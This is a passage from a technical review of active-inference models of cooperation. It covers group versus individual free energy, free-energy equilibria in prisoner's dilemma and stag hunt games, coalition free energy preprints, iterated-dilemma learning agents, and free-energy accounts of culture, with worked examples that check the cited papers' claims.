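| Half at the shared target, a quarter at each private target | 0 | 3.7 |
| All at the shared target | 0 | 2.5 |
| Scattered around the shared target to match the bell curve | 3.7 | 0 |

From the second row to the third, the group's free energy falls while the members do equally well. From the third to the fourth, it falls while the members move away from their targets. This happens because the divergence is zero only when the agents are spread as widely as the curve. The paper treats agents that move closer to the food as carrying out the group's inference, but under this formula they can get too close. The problem disappears if the curve is narrower than a cell.

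### Results for the four versions

Kaufmann and colleagues ran each version 180 times, three times from each starting cell. They call the results illustrative and present them in charts, with no averages or statistical tests in the text.

| Version | Weak agent, B | Targets pursued | Group-level free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Slower and less accurate than A | Shared and private about equally | No clear difference from theory of mind alone |
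| Theory of mind | Faster than baseline | Shared and private about equally | No clear improvement |
| Goal alignment | Slower than with theory of mind | Mostly shared | Clearly lower |
| Both | Clear improvement | Shared | Lowest |

In one run of the combined version, A works out where it is after 25 to 50 steps and quickly settles at the shared target. B wanders until about step 150, when it makes sense of A's behaviour and heads there too.

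Theory of mind alone helps B but does not noticeably help the group. With goal alignment alone, the group does better, but B is slower than it was with theory of mind. This does not clearly show a conflict between levels, because B gains an aligned goal and loses its theory of mind at the same time. Goal alignment also makes the individual task harder, since a single target is on average 15 cells from a random starting cell, while the nearest of two targets is 9.4 cells away. B still improves when goal alignment is added to theory of mind, presumably because A's behaviour is no longer ambiguous.

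An alterity of 0.5 gave a similar pattern, but Kaufmann and colleagues expect too much alterity to be harmful. They point to basketball, where novices pay more attention to their teammates while experts pay more attention to the game.

### How much of the agreement the modellers supplied

According to the paper, the agreement emerges from the agents' interactions, "rather than being imposed exogenously by incentives". That fairly describes how B uses theory of mind. Nobody tells B where to go, and it follows A's cues because they help it reach its own targets. But theory of mind alone didn't lower the group's free energy.

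The improvement at the group level came when the agents' goals were aligned, but the claim is much weaker for that result. In active inference, an agent's preferences are its incentives, and Kaufmann and colleagues removed the private ones. The agents never negotiate a common goal or discover that they have one. The researchers acknowledge that they assigned the shared goals from outside and that the change in preferences may seem "quite artificial". They also centred the group's model on the target they had set for both agents.

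A different group model could reverse the result. Suppose a group does best when its members spread equally over all three food sources. Its free energy is 0.06 when half the agents are at the shared target and a quarter are at each private one, and it rises to 1.10 when goal alignment sends everyone to the shared target. The levels would then conflict, even though the agents would be just as good at inferring and cooperating.

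The agents also give up very little, because they liked both targets equally. If each agent had preferred its private target by 9 to 1, moving to the shared target would raise the agent's surprise by about 2.2 under its original preferences. Under its new preferences that increase disappears, just as the heated room stopped being uncomfortable for an occupant who got used to it.

Theory of mind is also easier with only two agents. B has one partner to watch, an expert whose targets it knows. Two weak agents watching each other could reinforce each other's mistakes. The paper suggests that agents in large groups might need shared goals because they couldn't keep track of everyone's intentions.

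*Applying the Free Energy Principle to Complex Adaptive Systems*, an editorial for the journal issue that included the paper, says the model could serve as a workbench for simulating collective intelligence. That seems more accurate than calling the model a demonstration that agreement emerges. The paper proposes letting alterity and goal alignment change over time, which would be more informative. But if the changes were selected because they lowered the group's free energy, that selection would be an outside incentive.

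### When partners get in each other's way

Theory of mind helps a group more when its agents can obstruct one another. In *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025) put two agents on a three-by-three grid and gave one of them a separate model of the other's beliefs and goals. Neither agent's goals include the other's success.

In one task, two agents start at opposite corners and must swap places. The shortest routes cross in the middle, and agents that collide there are stuck permanently. Without theory of mind, both take the direct route and get stuck. With theory of mind, one agent predicts the other's move and goes around, so both arrive. The agent that goes around does better than it would have in a collision, but only it has to take a longer route.

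In the other task, both agents know of one apple, which only one can eat. Without theory of mind, they both go for it and one goes hungry. With theory of mind, one agent leaves the known apple to its partner and searches elsewhere, and in the reported run both find apples. The group does better here because the agents go to different places, so the goal alignment that helped on the ring would hurt.

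These results support part of the claim about endogenous agreement, because the modellers added no reward for cooperating. However, only one agent in each pair has theory of mind. If both reasoned this way, each might leave the known apple to the other. Pitliya and colleagues also assume that the agent knows its partner's goals, and they haven't tested directly opposed goals. They note that the computation needed for planning grows exponentially with the number of agents.

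### Predicting a partner without caring about it

In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) separate the ability to predict a partner from concern for how the partner fares. Their agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both get more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner gets nothing.

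Pairs that learned to predict each other but cared only about their own payoffs never cooperated in the same round, and both defected in 96% of rounds. Pairs that gave their partner's payoff a weight of 60% and their own 40% cooperated in 95% of rounds. Prediction can also help in some cases. When agents gave their partner's payoff a weight of 30% and faced a partner that copied their last move, planning two rounds ahead instead of one raised cooperation from 47% to 95%.

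Concern for a partner leaves an agent open to exploitation. If its partner is certain to defect, an agent that puts 60% weight on the partner's payoff values cooperation at 0.6 × 5, or 3, and defection at 1. It therefore keeps cooperating even when it correctly predicts the defection. In mixed pairs, the concerned agent earned 4.99 less per round than its selfish partner. The gap was the same whether or not the selfish partner had learned to model its opponent, so better prediction gave the selfish partner no extra advantage in this game. Cooperating with a defector lowers the exploited agent's own payoff but raises the pair's total from 2 to 5.

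An exploiter gains more from modelling another agent when that agent acts on what it sees. On the ring, suppose that A wants to keep B away from the shared target and knows how B interprets its behaviour. B is at the target, cell 30, but doesn't know it. If A stops at cell 20, B takes A to be at 30 and concludes that it is at 40 itself. B then moves back 10 cells to cell 20 and believes it has reached the target. A baseline agent would ignore A, so A couldn't fool it this way. B's model of A makes B easier to deceive, though a more accurate model of A's goals could protect it.

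*ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in games where the players' interests partly or completely conflict. Alon and colleagues argue that a deceiver must take its victim's perspective to know which actions will create false beliefs. An agent that reasons only a few steps about what others think is vulnerable to one that reasons further. As a defence, they let an agent detect behaviour that doesn't fit its model of its opponent and respond with a credible threat, even if it can't work out how the opponent is deceiving it. In their simulations, this reduced exploitation and made the outcomes more equal.

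B would find such a defence difficult to use, because it can sense little that would help it check A's behaviour. Even at the centre of the chemical signal, B would sense nothing for 20 steps in a row about 36% of the time, so a long stretch without sensing anything would give it little reason for suspicion.

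## Free-energy equilibria: each agent's minimum against the joint minimum

The selfish players that Albarracin and colleagues simulated defected together in almost every round. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. *Free-Energy Equilibria* (Hyland, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to agents that minimize free energy, and proposes studying cooperation by comparing these equilibria with joint free-energy minimization. Hyland developed the theory further in the chapter *Incentives and Interactions Between Boundedly Rational Agents* of a 2026 doctoral thesis.

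### What each agent minimizes

The theory covers games with a fixed number of steps, in which each agent may see only part of what happens. A history is a complete sequence of states, observations and actions.

An agent's world model assigns a probability to every history. It combines the agent's policy, which is its rule for choosing actions, with the agent's beliefs about its surroundings and the other agents. The agent's preference model assigns each history a probability proportional to exp(βU), where U is the agent's payoff and β is its rationality. The agent also has a prior policy, which describes what it does by habit.

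The agent picks the policy that minimizes the path divergence objective:

G = E[ −ln P̃(history) ] + D[ Q(history; policy) ‖ Q(history; prior policy) ]

Here Q is the world model and P̃ the preference model. The first term is the surprise the agent expects under its preferences, and the second is a penalty for departing from its habits. The agent follows its habits when β = 0 and nearly ignores them when β is very high. This penalty is common in economics, but active inference agents usually don't have it. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) describes models of bounded rationality as attempts to formalize decisions made with limited time, energy, memory and computing effort.

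The preferences need not be selfish. A history includes what other agents observe and do, so a preference model can favour histories in which a partner does well.

### When no agent can improve alone

A free-energy equilibrium is a set of policies in which no agent can lower its own G by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. The term describes only the policies. Active inference usually models the agents themselves as far from equilibrium with their surroundings.

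In the correlated variant, an outside signal such as a traffic light recommends an action to each agent. The agents are in equilibrium if none would gain by deciding, before it sees its recommendation, to ignore the signal. Following a signal adds a term to each agent's G, because it correlates choices that the agents would make independently by habit. For example, two people approach a pair of doorways from opposite sides, and each gets a payoff v if they choose different ones. If both choose at random, they succeed half the time. A signal that assigns them different doorways always works, but following it adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to each person's G, so with β = 1 it is worth following only if v is at least about 1.4.

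The mathematics is simpler in a one-shot game, where everyone acts once and at the same time. Apart from a constant, agent i minimizes

G_i = D[ π_i ‖ π_i⁰ ] − β × (expected payoff)

where π_i is its policy and π_i⁰ its prior policy. The best policy is then

π_i(a) ∝ π_i⁰(a) exp( β × expected payoff of a )

Economists call the version without habits a logit quantal response equilibrium. As with the spins, the agents choose better actions more often than worse ones, but not always. As β rises without limit, these equilibria approach Nash equilibria, although Hyland doesn't show that every Nash equilibrium is the limit of some free-energy equilibria. Every one-shot game has at least one free-energy equilibrium, but it is an open question whether every longer game with hidden information does.

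These results rest on four assumptions. The game has a finite length and finitely many states, actions and observations. Every agent knows the game, everyone's payoffs and the others' policies. Beliefs about the world stay fixed while policies change. Every prior policy gives each action a nonzero probability, because an action with a prior probability of zero would carry an infinite penalty.

Common knowledge of the game is probably the most demanding assumption. The general theory allows agents to have false models of the world and of each other, but the equilibrium results don't cover such agents. *Nash Equilibria and Undecidability in Generic Physical Interactions* (Fields and Glazebrook, 2024) starts from the premise that any physical interaction can be interpreted as a game. It argues that the Nash equilibrium concept is incomplete and undecidable because of no-go theorems (proofs that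 something is impossible). This doesn't undermine results about small games that the players fully understand, but it is a reason to be cautious about applying equilibrium concepts to physical systems in general.

### A dilemma with habits

In one prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and its partner gets 1. Cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2. Both players have β = 1 and cooperate half the time by habit.

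Defecting raises a player's payoff by 1 whatever its partner does, so the formula gives odds of e to 1 in favour of defecting. Each player therefore cooperates with probability 0.27 at equilibrium. Defecting every time would raise a player's payoff by another 0.27, but also its divergence from habit by 0.58.

The joint minimum reverses these odds. One player's cooperation raises the pair's total payoff by 1, so the summed free energy is lowest when each player cooperates with probability 0.73. The values in the table include the constant that the formula for G leaves out.

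| Stage | First player cooperates | Second player cooperates | G of first | G of second | Summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both follow their habits | 50% | 50% | 1.94 | 1.94 | 3.88 |
| The first player adjusts | 27% | 50% | 1.82 | 2.40 | 4.22 |
| Both have adjusted (equilibrium) | 27% | 27% | 2.28 | 2.28 | 4.56 |
| Joint minimum | 73% | 73% | 1.82 | 1.82 | 3.64 |

When the first player adjusts, it lowers its own free energy by 0.12 nats (the unit that natural logarithms give) and raises its partner's by 0.46. The partner then makes the same adjustment, which leaves both worse off than when they followed their habits. Their summed free energy ends up about 0.92 nats above the joint minimum. An agreement alone wouldn't keep them at the joint minimum, because each could lower its own free energy by 0.46 nats by going back to 27%.

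More rational players do worse:

| Rationality β | Cooperation at equilibrium | Cooperation at joint minimum | Total payoff at equilibrium | Total payoff at joint minimum | Gap in summed free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 38% | 62% | 4.76 | 5.24 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 27% | 73% | 4.54 | 5.46 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 5% | 95% | 4.09 | 5.91 | 5.43 |

The gap in free energy grows partly because β multiplies the payoffs in the formula, but the gap in total payoff also grows, from zero towards 2. Two players who ignore their payoffs and toss coins earn more on average than two perfectly rational players.

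### One function that serves its members badly

The two players do minimize something together. This game has a common potential, and adding the costs of departing from habit gives

Φ = D[ π₁ ‖ π₁⁰ ] + D[ π₂ ‖ π₂⁰ ] + β × (expected number of cooperators)

Whenever one player alone changes its policy, Φ changes by the same amount as that player's free energy. As the players adjust in turn, Φ falls from 1 to 0.88 and then to 0.76, its lowest possible value. At the joint minimum, Φ is 1.68.

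Up to a constant, Φ is also the divergence of the pair's behaviour from a distribution in which both players defect 53% of the time, exactly one defects 39% of the time and both cooperate 7% of the time. An observer could use that distribution as the pair's generative model and conclude that the pair is an agent that prefers mutual defection. Under this model, the pair would minimize its group-level free energy perfectly even though its members did badly by their own standards.

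As in the heated room, the levels conflict only within a range. If both players started at 90% cooperation, dropping to 73% would lower both Φ and the summed free energy. Below 73%, Φ keeps falling but the sum rises.

Any symmetric two-player prisoner's dilemma has a common potential that favours mutual defection, because each switch to defection benefits the player who makes it. In other games, the potential can favour the worse of two equilibria. In the stag hunt, two hunters get 4 each if both hunt a stag. A hunter who goes after hares gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone gets nothing. The game has two Nash equilibria, one where both hunt the stag and one where both hunt hares. If the hunters switch from hares to the stag one at a time, the first loses 3 and the second gains 1, so the potential favours hares.

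With even habits and β = 1, each hunter goes after the stag about 6% of the time in the only free-energy equilibrium. At β = 4, there is also an equilibrium in which each does so 97% of the time. Greater rationality can help in the stag hunt, but it doesn't guarantee that the hunters reach the better equilibrium.

The equilibrium can still differ from the joint minimum when the players have identical payoffs. If each player's cooperation adds 1 to both players' payoffs, then at β = 1 each cooperates with probability 0.73 at equilibrium, but 0.88 at the joint minimum. Each player bears the full penalty for departing from its own habits but receives only half the total benefit of its cooperation, so both cooperate too little. In this game, the equilibrium and the joint minimum converge at high β, since both approach certain cooperation.

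### Incentives that close the gap

Hyland describes several ways to influence boundedly rational agents. A designer can change their world models by giving them information, and their preference models through rewards, punishments or a shift in attention. The designer can also change the environment and let the agents discover that their old behaviour no longer benefits them.

Information alone wouldn't help in the dilemma, because defecting is better whatever the players believe about each other, but a payment between the players would help. If a defector has to pay its partner 2, cooperating becomes better by 1, and each player cooperates with probability 0.73. The payment makes a defector bear the loss it causes. Since the money stays within the pair, the total payoffs don't change, and the equilibrium is now the joint minimum.

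Whether the scheme benefits the players depends on who receives the fines. If defectors paid the 2 to an outsider, the players would cooperate just as often, but each would lose 0.54 in expected fines and gain only 0.46 from the extra cooperation, so both would be better off without the scheme.

Hyland asks what can go wrong when a designer assumes that agents are perfectly rational. In the dilemma, if defectors had to pay their partners 1.1, perfectly rational players would always cooperate, but players at β = 1 would cooperate only 52% of the time.

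An incentive can also turn into a habit. If the players got used to cooperating 73% of the time and the payment then stopped, they would cooperate 50% of the time instead of 27%. They would still cooperate less than at the joint minimum, because the new habit would also raise cooperation there to 88%.

Designers are boundedly rational too. Hyland mentions governments that offered bounties for pests, which led people to breed them. The chapter presents its ideas on incentives as preliminary and has no general result on when an incentive brings an equilibrium to the joint minimum.

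### A free energy for coalitions

Bouchaffra and colleagues claim a broader link between free energy and equilibrium, which they call the game-theoretic free energy principle. They present it in two preprints from 2026. Their collective free energy is not the sum of the members' free energies. It scores a probability distribution P over coalitions, which are subsets of agents that coordinate:

F(P) = E_P[ E(C) ] − H(P) / β

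Here H is entropy, and E(C), the energy of coalition C, is the negative of the coalition's value. The paper proves that F is lowest when P(C) is proportional to exp(−βE(C)), the Boltzmann distribution that the spins also follow. This is a standard result and the proof is sound, but the result doesn't involve the interests of any single agent.

They then claim that this distribution produces an approximate Nash equilibrium. In the first preprint, they argue that when an agent changes its policy, and with it the distribution over coalitions, the coalitions' expected energy can't fall by much, because the original distribution minimizes F. They conclude that the agent can't lower its own free energy by much either, but no step in the proof connects the two quantities. In the dilemma, a player lowers its own free energy by raising its partner's.

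The second preprint, *Coalition Free Energy and Adaptive Precision in Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Bouchaffra, Ykhlef and colleagues, 2026), makes the claim easier to check. It defines a coalition's value as the highest total payoff its members can achieve together. The agents draw a coalition from the Boltzmann distribution. The coalition's members play their best joint policy, and everyone else plays a fixed default action. The paper claims that with N agents, none can gain more than N ln 2 / β by deviating.

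The dilemma is a counterexample. If defection is the default, the pair has a value of 6 and each player alone has a value of 2. At β = 3, the pair forms almost every time, so both players nearly always cooperate. A player who defects instead gains about 1, which exceeds the claimed limit of 0.46. As β rises, the limit shrinks while the gain stays at about 1. The construction therefore produces the outcome with the highest total payoff, which isn't an equilibrium.

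They also claim that at very high β, the distribution concentrates on the coalitions with the highest value, and that these are the Nash equilibria. But a coalition is a set of players, while a Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies. In the dilemma, the coalition with the highest value is the pair, and its best joint policy, mutual cooperation, is not a Nash equilibrium.

Even a corrected theorem wouldn't guarantee a good joint outcome, since mutual defection is an exact Nash equilibrium.

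Bouchaffra and colleagues also measure synergy with the Harsanyi dividend, the part of a coalition's value that its smaller subsets don't account for. For the pair it is 6 − 2 − 2 = 2. They interpret a positive dividend as emergent cooperation, but here it measures what the players could gain by coordinating, even though they mostly defect at equilibrium.

### What the coalition studies tested

Neither preprint tests the equilibrium claim. The experiments mainly concern another prediction, that an agent has the most influence when its sensory precision is moderate. They measure influence by the Shapley value, an agent's average contribution to the coalitions it could join.

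The first preprint reports this pattern for neurons, fish and learning agents, but it models all three with versions of one formula. Bouchaffra and colleagues added a penalty to the formula to represent overfitting at high precision. Without the penalty, influence only rises with precision. For the fish, they chose the penalty's strength so that influence would peak near a precision of 2.7, and they then report the peak there. For the neurons, the printed formula and penalty put the peak at about 3.15, but the preprint reports it at 0.71.

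The second preprint uses recordings of vehicles at Swiss roundabouts. The researchers added noise of varying precision to the vehicles' positions and trained a model to predict each vehicle's next five positions from its last ten. Influence peaked at a precision of about 4.1. This result is better evidence for the prediction because it comes from real traffic. But a recorded vehicle can't change its policy, so the recordings can't show whether any driver would have gained by acting differently.

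They also simulated a flock, whose order peaked at a precision of about 9. But when they made the environment noisier over time, the highest of the four fixed precisions they tried, 10, worked best.

Bouchaffra and colleagues also claim that the collective free energy is at a minimum when each agent's precision maximizes that agent's influence. This would be a form of agreement between levels, but it relies on an approximation in which each agent's influence depends only on its own precision. The collective free energy is then a sum of separate terms, so each agent can be treated on its own.

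The sign in their formula is also a problem. The collective free energy equals the sum of the agents' Shapley values plus a constant, so putting every agent at its peak would maximize it. In discussing the theorem, they claim only that the collective free energy is stationary at that point, and they acknowledge that they haven't proved it is a minimum.

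## Active inference agents in repeated social dilemmas

Repeated play gives players a record of how their partner behaves, which they lack in a one-shot dilemma. If a player in the earlier dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 believes that its partner will cooperate with probability a when the player cooperates and probability b when it defects, its expected payoff is 1 + 2a for cooperating and 2 + 2b for defecting. Cooperating is therefore better when a exceeds b by more than one half. A selfish player that has learned beliefs meeting this condition can reach the joint minimum by minimizing its own expected free energy.

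### Learning what follows each move

Demekas, Heins and Klein (2023), in *An analytical model of active inference in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, study two agents that start without any opinion about each other. Each agent observes which of four states the last round produced: both cooperated, both defected, or only one of them did. For each state and each move of its own, it counts what happened next. The two possible results start with a count of one half each, and every experience adds the learning rate η to one of the counts. After n rounds in which mutual defection followed mutual defection, the agent gives its next defection the following chance of meeting cooperation:

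p = 0.5 / (1 + ηn)

The agent plans only one round ahead. Apart from a constant, its expected free energy is

G(move) = −(expected payoff) − (uncertainty about the outcome)

where uncertainty is the entropy of the predicted outcome in nats. The table shows the choice after a round of mutual defection, with η = 0.3.

| Move | Expected payoff | Uncertainty | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect, at the start | 3 | 0.69 | −3.69 |
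| Defect, after nine mutual defections | 2.27 | 0.40 | −2.67 |
| Cooperate, never tried | 2 | 0.69 | −2.69 |

Both agents defect at first. After nine rounds, cooperating has a slightly lower expected free energy (G) than defecting, so both try it. Defecting still has the higher expected payoff, and an agent that considered only payoffs would never have switched. Demekas and colleagues say that their model leaves out the information-seeking part of G. The remaining part still favours actions with uncertain outcomes, because the agent's preferences are spread over several outcomes and a spread-out prediction matches them better.

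After their first mutual cooperation, both agents defect again in the hope of getting 4, because neither has any experience of what follows mutual cooperation. For a while they alternate, cooperating after mutual defection and defecting after mutual cooperation. After defecting in this way has failed to get them 4 nine times, they also cooperate after mutual cooperation, and from about round 27 they do so permanently. Each agent's surprise at the outcome is then 1.44, compared with 2.44 under mutual defection, and the pair has reached its joint minimum.

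When the agents are identical, the learning rate affects only how soon they cooperate, and doubling it halves the wait. The precision of their preferences multiplies the payoffs, and raising it delays cooperation. Doubling the precision extends the first phase from nine rounds to 15, but the agents still cooperate eventually at any finite precision.

These results for identical agents are analytic, but the published formula for the first switch is approximate. It gives 9.3 rounds here, while solving the equation directly gives 8.4. The paper also puts the second switch at 1.5 times the round number of the first, but its equations imply three times, because in the second phase the agents defect after mutual cooperation only every other round.

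### Cooperation between mirror images

Identical agents that always pick the better move make the same move in every round. Each therefore learns that its own defection goes with its partner's, even though they choose simultaneously and neither can influence the other's current move. An agent that defected alone during steady cooperation would get a payoff of 4 in that round. The agents' beliefs fit the record but are wrong about what a lone defection would achieve. These agents cooperate because they are alike, not because either is rewarding the other for past cooperation.

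Demekas and colleagues report that the agents learn a strategy called Pavlov, which cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. They checked this by switching off learning and pairing an agent with a random player. But the agents had never seen a round in which only one of them cooperated, so their beliefs about what follows such a round were still uniform. Uniform beliefs favour defection, so the half of the strategy that defects after mismatched moves comes from the starting beliefs, not from learning.

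Agents with different learning rates can fail to cooperate. With rates of 0.3 and 0.2, the faster learner is ready to cooperate after nine rounds and the slower one only after 13. The faster agent cooperates alone, gets a payoff of 1 and becomes less willing to try again, while the slower one gets 4 and becomes more willing to defect. They then stay in mutual defection unless they later happen to cooperate in the same round, which can lead to lasting cooperation.

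No formula covers these cases, so the researchers simulated many pairs of learning rates. Cooperation was most common when the rates were similar, but the pattern was irregular, and small changes could change the outcome. When the agents chose their moves with some randomness, they cooperated on average across a wider range of learning-rate pairs. An occasional mistake can end a run of mutual defection and let the agents learn the results of cooperating.

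### Separate beliefs about each player

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give each agent a separate belief about every other player's tendency to cooperate. An agent that learns only about joint game states can't tell which of its expectations concern a particular partner. The agent in their model multiplies the probabilities for each player to predict a joint outcome. It observes everyone's moves but doesn't know their payoffs. Every 18 to 30 rounds, it revises its beliefs about how the players' tendencies change after its own moves.

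Because the beliefs are about players, an agent can carry them into another game when the payoffs change partway through the simulations. The table gives one player's payoffs in the two-player games.

| Game | Both cooperate | Only the partner defects | Only this player defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Chicken, as printed | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Chicken, in the stated order | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
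| Stag hunt | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

In Chicken, mutual defection is the worst result for both players, like a collision between two drivers who refuse to swerve. According to the paper, mutual cooperation should pay more than cooperating with a defector, but its printed table reverses these two payoffs, which affects what the Chicken results mean.

In one run, two agents played Chicken for 500 rounds and then the stag hunt for another 500, with a ten-round transition. At first, both mixed cooperation and defection. At about round 250, one agent began to defect consistently after revising its model, and the other cooperated. Variational free energy, which here reflects how surprising the latest moves were, then stayed low except when an agent made an unlikely move.

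The new payoffs reversed the agents' roles. The defector expected its partner to cooperate, so it now expected to earn 4 by hunting the stag, compared with 3 by defecting. The cooperator expected its partner to defect, so it switched to defecting, which would earn it 2 rather than 1. As each adapted to what the other had just stopped doing, both became so uncertain that every possible observation was about equally surprising. They then settled on mutual cooperation. Variational free energy would also have fallen if they had settled on mutual defection, because it depends on how well they predict each other, not on how much they earn.

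### Which equilibrium the hunters reach

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues ran 50 trials each of the two-player sequence and several three-player versions. In one three-player version, two hunters are enough to catch the stag. In another, all three must hunt. A third also needs all three but lowers the payoff for defecting on two cooperators from 3 to 2. The next table also gives the lowest probability of cooperation a player must expect from each of the others for hunting to be worthwhile, assuming they choose independently.

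| Stag hunt after Chicken | Probability needed | Where the trials ended |
|---|---|---|
| Three players, two needed | 19% | All in cooperation |
| Two players, both needed | 50% | Most in cooperation |
| Three players, all needed, lower payoff for defecting | 58% | Most in defection |
| Three players, all needed | 71% | All in defection |

In the stag hunt, all three players cooperate when only two are needed, and none do when all three are needed. The researchers find this somewhat paradoxical. The thresholds explain much of it, and the history of play explains the rest. The earlier games of three-player Chicken always ended with one defector and two cooperators. If two hunters are enough, the two cooperators catch the stag and have no reason to stop, and the defector gains by joining them. If all three are needed, the two cooperators expect the defector to spoil the hunt, so they give up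 just as the defector becomes willing to help.

In another set of trials, the agents first played the version that needs two hunters and then the one that needs all three. This time they kept cooperating in the harder game. Its payoffs were the same as before, but the agents now expected one another to cooperate. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that agreement between levels can depend on learned beliefs. The version that needs all three hunters resembles a public-goods game with a threshold, and active inference researchers seem to have done little work on public-goods games.

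### What the summed expected free energy measures

Once the two stag hunters are predictable, their summed expected free energy is about 0.9 if both cooperate and 4.9 if both defect. In both cases, neither hunter can lower its own expected free energy by changing its move alone. Agents can therefore each minimize their own expected free energy without minimizing the total, as they do when both defect.

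The results for Chicken are harder to interpret. An agent's expected free energy is lower when it is more uncertain about the others' next moves, because it expects to learn more. When a group settles into a routine, this uncertainty disappears and the summed expected free energy rises, even if the players earn just as much as before.

Two players who each cooperate or defect with equal probability have a total expected payoff of 5 under either version of the table, and their uncertainties add up to 1.4 nats. When one settles on defecting and the other on cooperating, the total payoff rises to 7 with the printed payoffs or 6 with the stated order. The summed expected free energy, excluding the value of improving the model, falls by 0.6 with the printed payoffs and rises by 0.4 with the stated order. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues report that it fell, which suggests that the simulations used the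 printed payoffs.

They also report that it rose in three-player Chicken, and attribute the rise to two of the three players having to choose the worse action. But the total payoff also rises, from 7.5 at the mixed equilibrium to 10 with the payoffs as printed, or to 8 if the payoffs follow the stated order. The summed expected free energy still rises with either set of payoffs, because 3.6 nats of uncertainty disappear.

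They describe this outcome as a Nash equilibrium that isn't socially optimal. That is correct with the stated order, because the players would get 9 in total if all three cooperated. With the printed payoffs, they would get only 6 by all cooperating, and the equilibrium has the highest total of any outcome. A rise in summed expected free energy is therefore not enough to show that the members are doing worse.

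### Caring about the partner's payoff

Agents can also cooperate because they care about their partner's payoff, as some of those that Albarracin and colleagues simulated did. Their dilemma has payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. If an agent gives its partner's payoff a weight of λ and its own 1 − λ, and expects its partner to cooperate with probability p, then

advantage of cooperating = 5λ − 1 − p

Cooperating is always worse than defecting when the agent gives its partner no weight (λ = 0), and always better when λ is above 0.4. Between these values, an agent that plans one round ahead is less willing to cooperate the more it expects its partner to cooperate, because defecting gains it 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. At λ = 0.3, it prefers to cooperate only if it thinks its partner is more likely to defect than to cooperate. Trust therefore discourages cooperation here, whereas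 it made cooperation possible in the stag hunt.

The simulations gave both agents the same weight, with and without learning about the partner:

| Weight on partner's payoff | Mutual cooperation with learning | Mutual cooperation without learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19.5% | 1.5% |
| 0.4 | 53% | 28.5% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 83% |
| 0.7 | 99% | 99.7% |

The modellers gave the two agents the same goal by setting the weights to 0.5, so that each agent scores a move by half the pair's total payoff. The agents still miss mutual cooperation in 17% of rounds because they choose with some randomness.

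Learning a partner's habits matters more when an agent looks further ahead. At a weight of 0.4, planning three rounds ahead instead of one lowered mutual cooperation from 53% to 46%. The partners in these pairs hardly responded to the agent's previous move, so cooperating now did little to make them cooperate later. As we saw earlier, planning further ahead raises cooperation with a partner that copies the agent's last move, because that partner returns cooperation. At a weight of 0.3, planning two rounds ahead instead of one also raised the agent's payoff from 2.37 to 2.93 per round.

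### When trust outlasts its grounds

Beliefs that support cooperation can persist after the partner changes. Suppose a player that always defects replaces one of the two mirror-image agents just after they have settled into cooperation. The remaining agent defects after being exploited, but it has also learned that cooperating after mutual defection brings cooperation. Under the same learning rule with η = 0.3, it would keep cooperating roughly every other round for more than 20 rounds. It would average about 1.5 per round over that time, less than the 2 it could get by always defecting.

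Shah and Pashea (2026), in *Partner-Specific Affective Precision in Social Active Inference*, study a similar delay in an agent that keeps a separate level of confidence in its model of each of its four partners. In each round, the agent can invest up to 5 of its 10 units with one partner. It gains half of what it invests if the partner cooperates and loses the whole investment if the partner defects, so its expected profit from investing in that round is positive only if the partner is more than two-thirds likely to cooperate.

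The agent's confidence in a model rises when the model gave the partner's actual response a probability above one half, and falls otherwise. The agent can therefore become as confident in its model of a partner that always defects as in its model of one that always cooperates. In the simulations, confidence correlated at −0.66 with surprise at the partner's responses and at only 0.09 with payoff. Higher confidence makes the agent commit more firmly to the plan that the model favours.

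In one condition, the partner cooperated 70% of the time until round 31, when its rate dropped to 10%. Confidence from the earlier rounds continued to shape the agent's choices after the change and delayed its adjustment, but over the whole episode the agent still earned 58 units more than a version without the confidence mechanism. Because the partners followed scripts and had no free energy of their own, the study can't show how a betrayal affects a pair's combined free energy.

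A partner that defects 90% of the time is easier to predict than one that cooperates 70% of the time. Once the agent has learned that its partner has switched from the second pattern to the first, it can be less surprised by the partner's responses, and more confident, than it was before the betrayal, even though investing with that partner is no longer profitable.

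## Whether societies and cultures minimize free energy as single agents

People act on expectations about strangers as well as partners they know. A driver expects other drivers to stop at a red light, and a customer expects newcomers to join the back of the queue. Free energy accounts of culture make two claims. The weak claim is that individuals minimize free energy and culture supplies many of the expectations they share. The strong claim is that a society has its own Markov blanket, generative model and free energy, which would make it a single agent. Evidence for the weak claim doesn't establish the strong one, because people can share a custom without forming an agent.

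### Culture as a source of expectations

The best-known statement of the weak claim is *Thinking through other minds*, a 2020 article by Veissière, Constant and colleagues. They argue that people learn the norms of their culture by inferring what other people expect and by taking part in the culture's practices, which direct their attention. In their view, other people's expectations are the main source of the regularities that humans use to predict and organize behaviour.

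Suppose a visitor expects strangers to greet him with a handshake 90% of the time and a bow 10% of the time. In a country where people bow, each greeting has a surprise of 2.3. Once he expects a bow 90% of the time, the surprise falls to 0.1. It would have fallen just as much if the local custom were a different greeting and he had learned that instead, so the weak claim explains why people adopt customs but doesn't tell us whether those customs are good for them.

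A custom can persist when nobody likes it. Every employee in an office might want to leave at five but stay until seven because each thinks the others expect it. They predict one another correctly, but their surprise relative to their preferences stays high.

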